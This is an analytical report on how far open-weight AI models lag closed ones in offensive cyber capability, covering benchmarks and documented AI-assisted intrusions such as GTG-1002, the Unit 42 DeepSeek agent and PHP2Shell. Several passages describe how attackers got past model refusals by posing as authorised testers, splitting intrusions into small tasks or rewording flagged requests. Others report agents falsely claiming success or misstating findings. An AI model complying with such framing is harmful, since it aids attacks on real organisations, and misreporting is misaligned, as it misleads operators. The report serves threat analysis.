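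Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower in its first evaluation but later completed it in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The closed-model date for CyScenarioBench is less certain than the others because the reports on Irregular's tests conflict.

The open-weight date for The Last Ones is based on a single completion, so the average number of steps completed is a steadier comparison. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16, which puts the lag at about five months. Kimi K3's lag was three to four months when measured by completion.

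The evidence that GLM-5.3 can finish browser exploits is stronger, because it doesn't come only from ExploitBench or from Anthropic. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. Working alone, the model used them to compromise six recent Firefox releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per attack. Firefox does not use V8, the engine in ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3's skill evidently extends beyond that engine. The fixes were also too recent for the model to have memorised other people's exploits for those flaws.

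If no open-weight model has crossed a threshold, we can measure only a minimum lag, which is the time between the releases of the closed model and the latest open-weight model that was tested and failed. GLM-5.3's result on CyScenarioBench shows that open-weight models were still below Mythos Preview's level on that benchmark more than four months after Mythos Preview's release. Nearly eight months had passed by early December 2026, but we can't use that as the minimum lag because Irregular had not tested newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might cross the threshold.

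Leaving minimum lags out of an average makes open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Exact lags are available only for thresholds that open-weight models have already crossed, and those tend to be the easier ones.

### What a month is worth

A lag in months measures how old the closed models are that an open-weight model has matched, but not how much better the newest closed models are. The lag is the closed models' lead in points divided by the number of points they gain each month. For example, a hypothetical lead of 200 points is a lag of eight months if closed models gain 25 points a month. If both kinds of model then speed up to 50 points a month, the lead stays at 200 points but the lag falls to four months.

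Something like this may have happened between 2025 and 2026. AISI also measures time horizons on its cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised that to 4.7 months. If the horizon doubles every d months, a model L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d).

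| Doubling time | Lag of 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | Lag of 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 to 2.4 times shorter | 1.4 to 1.8 times shorter |
| 5.7 months | 2.1 to 3.4 times shorter | 1.6 to 2.3 times shorter |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 to 4.4 times shorter | 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter |

If the doubling time stayed constant, the gap narrowed. But if it fell from eight months in 2025 to 4.7 months in 2026, the factor went from 1.7–2.4 to 1.8–2.8, so the gap stayed about the same or widened slightly.

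The case for narrowing is somewhat better, because AISI's estimate of 4.7 months covers the period since late 2024 and so includes 2025. Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months, reported by The Decoder, also covers the period since 2024. But a single rate can average out a slow year followed by a few fast months. AISI made its two estimates only three months apart, and they differ by nearly half, so the newest models must have strongly influenced the second one.

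These factors matter most for attacks near the limit of what closed models can do. Assume again that the chance of failure per minute of human work is constant, and that the open-weight model's horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. If the closed model completes 90% of attacks of a certain length, the open-weight model completes 74% to 83% of them. If the closed model completes half, the open-weight model completes 14% to 29%.

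Token budgets can shift the estimates as much as the choice of model does. With a larger budget, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that rise equals about ten months of progress, although retries account for some of it. An attacker who spends heavily on a cheap open-weight model could therefore close much of the measured lag, as long as the model doesn't stall.

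### The jump in April 2026

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite even with the token limit, and AISI says that without the limit it could no longer calculate a reliable horizon. AISI doesn't know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 is three months ahead (one to five months).

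AISI's figure of four to seven months is the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model matches. Defenders need to know how long an open-weight model will take to match today's best closed one. The two lags are the same while progress is steady, but they differ after a jump like Mythos Preview's. If open-weight models had continued along the old trend, they would have needed about 11 to 14 months to reach Mythos Preview, which is the usual four to seven months plus the seven by which it was ahead of the trend.

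GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in only four to five months, so open-weight models also improved sharply on that test. It had not caught up on CyScenarioBench. The time to prepare after April was therefore short for V8 exploits and longer for whole attacks.

It is also somewhat uncertain when Mythos Preview's abilities first existed. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5, from the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April. Anthropic therefore had a model at roughly GPT-5.5's level some time before April. Some testers used the early version, so the change of version, along with chance, could explain part of the rise from three to six completions on The Last Ones.

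The choice of dates changes the lag by weeks. The lag from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 is 4.2 months. It is 4.9 months if measured to 4 September, the later of the two reported release dates for GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, but they count back from their own article of 29 September.

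Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had from 7 April until the release of GLM-5.3's weights to prepare. Most criminals never had access to Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have been the first model they could use to build exploits of this kind.

### Post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, which produces the base model. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems, partly by practising tasks that a program can check. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits the improvement to post-training, according to eWeek and Noze's post *GLM-5.3*.

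GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are an unusually informative pair because the base model cannot explain the difference between them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of ExploitBench capabilities in CAISI's measurement, and GLM-5.3 reached 54.4% in Z.ai's. If the capabilities were equally difficult, that would be a gain of about 257 points on CAISI's scale, nearly the whole gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on that test. The exact gain is uncertain because different organisations measured the two scores.

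Post-training also seems to have helped with long attacks, since GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's scenarios and GLM-5.2 completed none. The improvement was smaller than on exploits, perhaps because the training Axios describes had the model practice finding vulnerabilities. Such tasks are easier to set up and check than a 20-hour intrusion with many possible routes.

If post-training can add this much in two months, open-weight models could catch up quickly, without waiting for a new generation of base models. But closed developers can use the same methods, so post-training favours open-weight models only if their base models have more untapped ability, or if training a strong base model is the harder part and open-weight developers have already done it.

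### Alleged distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If open-weight developers distil closed models, the lag is partly the time they need to collect outputs and train on them. They could then stay close behind those models but would struggle to overtake them.

There is little public evidence that distillation drives the cyber results. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* discusses GLM-5.1, a Z.ai model that critics allege is a distillation of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks, which might mean it was tuned for them. But it also did better on a private test of ten scenarios based on real vulnerabilities, one of which allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. Even if GLM-5.1 was distilled from Opus 4.6, copying cannot fully explain how it did better. Ten scenarios are too few, though, to be sure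 that GLM-5.1 is the better model.

GLM-5.3's complete exploits are also hard to explain by distillation alone. The closed models that could finish V8 exploits were either unavailable to the public or refused most advanced cyber requests, so Z.ai would have struggled to collect many examples of finished exploits from them. It could still have distilled general skills, such as planning and recovering from errors, which help in any long task.

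The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. That is plausible, since a model trained on another model's outputs may learn common techniques but see few examples of the rarest and hardest steps. However, test scores cannot show how Moonshot trained the model, because a model that was simply given little practice at exploits would score similarly.

There would be better evidence if closed developers stopped outsiders from collecting their models' outputs on a large scale. If the lag then grew, distillation was probably important. If open-weight models kept up, post-training on their developers' own tasks would be the more likely explanation.

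### Signs of a closing or widening gap

Zero Energy is the clearest near-term test. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to solve it, came out on 3 September 2026. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months holds, the first open-weight model to match GPT-6 Astra would come out between early January and early April 2027. If an open-weight model solves Zero Energy before January, that would be good evidence that the gap is closing on long attacks. If AISI tests the leading open-weight models and none released by April can solve it, the lag has grown beyond AISI's estimate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, so a single lucky success by an open-weight model would not match it.

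The best sign that the lag is closing would be an open-weight model that completes at least half of its runs on The Last Ones. If GLM-5.3 could do that, the lag for reliable completion would be at most five months. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November, were the first open-weight model to do it, the lag would be about seven months. More than ten runs per model would make either result more convincing.

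If the gap is closing, the difference in scores between open-weight and closed models released at about the same time should also shrink. If the lag falls from six months to three but the difference in points stays the same, closed models have been improving faster and open-weight models have kept pace. A smaller difference in points on tests with room for higher scores would show that open-weight models are catching up. Private tests are the most useful for this because developers cannot tune their models to them.

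The difference between the lag on short tasks and the lag on long attacks is also worth tracking. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks. If the long-attack lag fell to match the short-task lag, open-weight models would be losing the particular disadvantage in sustaining long attacks that several testers have noticed. If open-weight models kept matching closed ones on short tasks while closed models completed attacks on increasingly difficult networks, overall scores could make the gap look small even as it grew on long attacks.

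The gap could also widen because developers withhold what they have. Moonshot and Tencent have reportedly weakened the cyber abilities of their latest models. If others do the same, the best open-weight model for attacks will get older while closed models improve. In that case, CAISI's Chinese trend line could keep rising, because it can include models whose weights nobody outside the company can download.

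## Attacks in the real world, and which models they used

Unlike testers, who can record everything a model does, investigators of real attacks usually have only the traces that the attacker failed to remove. These may not show which model was used or how much of the work people did. The best-known case involves a closed model, and most public information about the case comes from the company that sells the model.

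### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The group built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks for Claude, and got around Claude's refusals by telling it that it worked for a security company carrying out authorised tests.

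Claude surveyed networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected credentials, moved between machines and sorted stolen data by its likely value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The human operators chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

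Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Nobody outside the company could check it, because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise (details such as addresses and file fingerprints that let other companies look for the same intruder in their own records). Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica he didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others pointed out that the group relied on common hacking tools and that few of its attacks succeeded.

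The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a model can do nearly all of the actions while people make the most important decisions. For example, scanning a network takes thousands of small actions, while deciding what to steal takes one. Five human interventions would divide a campaign into about six shorter runs, none of them an end-to-end completion. That fits the test results from the time, in which Opus 4.5, released two months after Anthropic detected the campaign, never finished The Last Ones.

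In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, showing that closed models could sustain a long operation outside a simulation.

### Attacks that used open-weight models

In the clearest record of an open-weight model attacking on its own, the attack failed. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent was a DeepSeek model running in a free harness called Hermes Agent.

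In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent searched for copies of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that had a known flaw. It found 84 copies online and identified one as vulnerable, but that copy's settings blocked the exploit. The agent dropped Langflow, compared ten other kinds of software and picked n8n, an automation program with 25,209 copies exposed in China alone. It sampled about 100 of those, probed around 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. None had the publicly accessible form the exploit needed.

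Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the hacker after the first task. It concludes that the workflow is a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", but that overstates the result, because the agent never gained a foothold in any target. The agent did show judgement in abandoning a dead end for a better target, which the agents in Liu and colleagues' simulated networks often lacked. Whether it could have carried out the rest of an intrusion is unknown.

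The same hacker did succeed by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. A closed model may have helped, because the hacker had given OpenAI's Codex full access to the folders used for developing exploits. The hacker had also limited the storage of Codex's responses, and Unit 42 found none of the conversations with it. DeepSeek may therefore have done a smaller share of the work than appears in the surviving logs.

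An open-weight model also took part in attacks that worked. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), by the threat-intelligence company Hunt.io, describes files that intruders left on an unprotected server. The intruders had compromised a Thai government system, an Afghan government application and two Taiwanese companies. Their logs identify the reasoning model as DeepSeek V4-Pro, running inside Claude Code. (Finding Claude Code on a server therefore does not prove that the attacker used Claude.)

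The sessions date from 8 to 12 June, but Hunt.io does not report how long the agent worked between instructions. It calls the exploitation "hands-on" and thinks the files came from several people working separately. V4-Pro had done poorly on The Last Ones, so people probably did much of what the model could not. The targets may also have been easier than The Last Ones. One of the Taiwanese companies had left working access keys in files that anyone could read from its website.

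In *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), Hunt.io reports finding a second campaign with different targets. The operator used a framework called SecFlow to assign tasks to agents running on Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek. The deepest intrusion was into a Beijing district government's systems, where the operator took credentials, 822 staff account records and some medical documents.

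The operator could swap models without changing the task, so the model behind each step is uncertain. Some settings named DeepSeek but sent requests through the operator's private relay, which could have passed them to any model. Others sent requests to DeepSeek's official address, which is better evidence that DeepSeek was used.

SecFlow also made a mistake similar to those in Rahman and colleagues' study of failed runs. One agent claimed without good evidence to have exploited a flaw, and the framework passed the claim on to later agents as fact. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the agents kept receiving work that assumed the exploit had succeeded.

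Reports of an autonomous attack on Taiwan's government appeared in August. They were based on files that the Israeli cybersecurity company Dream had found in an online archive. According to Tom's Hardware, up to eight agents worked in parallel over four days in early July. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When an approach failed, the system had another agent research an alternative.

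The two harnesses in the attackers' tool, Hermes and OpenClaw, are open-source, and headlines applied that label to the whole tool. Dream could not determine which model the harnesses ran. It found that the operators had presented the attack to the model as an authorised test, but this doesn't help to identify the model, because open-weight and closed models both refuse some openly malicious requests.

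Taiwan's digital ministry attributes less of the hacking to the agents than Dream does. Its investigation found a mixture of manual and agent-assisted hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. In SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore calls the attack "near-autonomous" rather than fully autonomous because people chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the tool. Dream refused to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't determine how much the agents did alone.

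| Attack | Model | Time without human help | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow and n8n, May 2026 | DeepSeek, from session logs and its official address | One session, with no later instructions recovered | One person in Zhuhai, China, known by two aliases |
| Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, from logs | Not reported | Suspected Chinese operators, no group named |
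| Beijing district and others, mid-2026 | Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek, from settings files | Not reported | A Chinese-speaking operator using the name Nie |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown, within a four-day campaign | Probably linked to China, according to Dream; Taiwan names no country |

None of these is a confirmed case of an open-weight model carrying out a long attack from start to finish by itself, and no such case appears to be public. In the successful attacks, either people did part of the work or it is unclear which model was used.

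### What investigators can see

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. The developer of a closed model sees every request, even when the attacker tries to hide. The hacker in Unit 42's investigation reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools through a third-party service to make the traffic harder to trace, but OpenAI had flagged and disabled an account it links to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted the company.

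Developers of closed models also publish some of what they see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and follows three such reports in 2025. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private server, no developer can see how it is used.

This difference can greatly distort the public record. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders discover 5% of attacks that use privately hosted models and 50% of those that use closed ones. If there were ten attacks of each kind, the chance that outsiders would discover none of them would be about 60% for privately hosted models and 0.1% for closed ones.

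An attacker using an open-weight model may not host it themselves. The hacker Unit 42 described used DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could have kept records, as OpenAI did. Unit 42 reports what OpenAI saw and did, but nothing comparable from DeepSeek. Some of the missing evidence may therefore be on the servers of companies that don't publish it.

Investigators can also recover evidence from the attacker's computer. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that tools such as Claude Code and Codex leave logs of the user's prompts on the machine where they run, and Cisco Talos has collected many such logs from attackers. A harness can keep these logs whether the model runs remotely or locally. For example, Unit 42 used Hermes Agent's session logs to follow the DeepSeek agent's reasoning from one target to the next.

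Attackers' files are hard to get. Hunt.io found some on servers that anyone could browse. In Unit 42's case, the agent exposed the operation when it responded to a request for a file server by publishing the hacker's entire home directory. The known cases therefore come largely from careless attackers, and a disciplined intelligence service could have done far more with an open-weight model without leaving anything to find.

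Even when attackers don't make that kind of mistake, honeypots (decoy machines) record when an attack arrived, where it came from, which exploit it used and what the intruder did next. In October 2026, Adel Karimi of the AI search company Perplexity recorded intruders using new flaws in the programming language PHP to run commands on his honeypots, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. The intruders then tried and failed to download files.

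A command looks the same whether a person, Claude or DeepSeek wrote it. Palisade Research has tried to detect AI agents with honeypots, which are decoy machines, by planting instructions that a language model might obey and timing the replies. These tests may show that a visitor is an agent but not which model it uses. A single decoy also captures just the start of an intrusion, so it cannot show whether the agent would have kept going for the next 20 hours.

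### Black October

The flaws that Karimi's visitors used are part of a series of security failures that practitioners call Black October. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, lists five that became public between 16 and 23 October 2026. They affected PHP, which runs about 70% of websites; Brotli, a compression library that many other programs contain; Plex, a home media program; GitLab, where developers store code; and eMudhra, a company that certifies the identity of websites.

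The two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm because they can let an outsider run programs on a web server. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, the firm Calif found them with OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz found them with in-house models. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.6 Sol, which a skilled researcher used through OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Details leaked before the fix was ready, so volunteers had to rush to repair PHP while attackers studied the same information.

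AI sped up the discovery of the vulnerability, but much of the damage came from older problems. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 and hadn't considered it a concern. They have one full-time employee. About 73% of PHP installations ran versions that nobody actively supported any more.

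None of these accounts credits an open-weight model with finding any of the flaws, but open-weight models may have had a part in the most serious documented attack that followed. On 23 and 24 October, intruders used PHP2Shell and a Linux flaw to take full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and a management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* reports that they then stole credentials and listed the users in the network of an organisation affiliated with the US government.

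Dream investigated this attack too and found Claude Code on the attackers' systems, along with hacking tools set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. Unit 42 confirmed the attackers' tools and results. But Dream has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, and Tom's Guide calls AI's exact role unclear.

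Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that taking over a firewall took less than 15 minutes. The attackers spent longer on preparation, studying the firewall's software and tailoring their exploit to nine versions of it. Even then, only about one attempt in ten succeeded.

Hacktron tested whether models could do this kind of tailoring. It gave five models an exploit that worked on one server and asked them to adapt it to another, which ran MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The models could reach the second server only through web requests.

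| Model | Kind | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 hours 28 minutes | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 hours 10 minutes | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Worked on a local copy only | Over 20 hours | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | Failed at the first stage | Over 20 hours | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Failed at the first stage | Over 18 hours | $120 |

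The test covered one target, apparently with one run per model. If all five models were equally good and two succeeded, there would be a one in ten chance that both were the closed ones. GLM-5.3's failure is still informative, because it could finish the exploit on its own machine, where it could see what the program was doing, but not on a remote server that gave it very little information. ExploitBench gives a model much better feedback, so GLM-5.3's success there may be weak evidence of how well it can attack machines it can't inspect.

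Hacktron suggests that this gap helps explain why PHP2Shell led to millions of attempted attacks but few confirmed break-ins. It reasons that attackers mostly have open-weight models, which can't adapt the exploit. That may be part of the explanation, but the firewall attackers adapted it within days, with or without help from AI. Hacktron also points out that stolen data is hard to sell and that hackers can go to prison. Some break-ins may also not have come to light yet. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln told Information Age that confirmed ones usually surface weeks or months later.

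### Lambert, Uren and the Five Eyes agencies

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He expected open-weight models to speed up an existing problem, and thought people who predicted unprecedented harm were about to be proved wrong.

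In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" was a poor word for a period in which the whole industry will have to change how it handles software, at great expense. He also gives more credit to those in AI safety who had calmly predicted a new era of instability. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and sees evidence only of the first. He adds that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone who can break into Firefox still has to get somebody to visit a page that carries the exploit.

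Black October is a slightly odd reason for Lambert to doubt himself, because the AI models known to have found the PHP flaws were not open-weight. It still bears on his argument indirectly, because Ament and colleagues' Firefox trial showed that GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into working attacks. As closed models find more flaws, open-weight models have more fixes to work from until everybody installs them. According to Wiz's data, nearly half of the organisations originally affected by PHP2Shell were still vulnerable after a week.

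His original evidence was also weaker than he made it sound. A month without visible harm is short compared with O'Reilly's figure of weeks or months, and misuse of privately hosted models is the least likely to become public.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already sounded more worried in June 2026, when they warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats and called on organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep offensive AI away from malicious users. He agrees, and wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

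Uren's main example is a young man in Ethiopia who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. His prompts were often vague and left the model to fill in the technical details. He told the models that he had permission. They flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and continued. Uren concludes that a model can't distinguish a criminal from a security tester without information about who is asking. He thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight Qwen model on his own computer, though nobody has reported testing that.

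The example is good evidence that refusals alone don't stop ordinary hacking. It is weaker evidence against identity checks, which give a developer some of the context Uren says is missing. Uren was also writing in June, when he thought open-weight models could speed up an expert's work but not run a fully automated campaign. In Hacktron's October test, none of the open-weight models could do what a restricted Claude model did in under four hours. For attacks that need exploits of that kind, restricting the best closed models still kept a capability from most attackers.

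Lambert and Uren both expect societies to cope by repairing software faster, and the agencies' call to prepare is consistent with that. Lambert is more confident that faster repairs will be enough. A long public outage traced to an open-weight model would be strong evidence against his view, but a winter with no reported attacks would support it much less, because attacks could have happened without anyone finding the logs.
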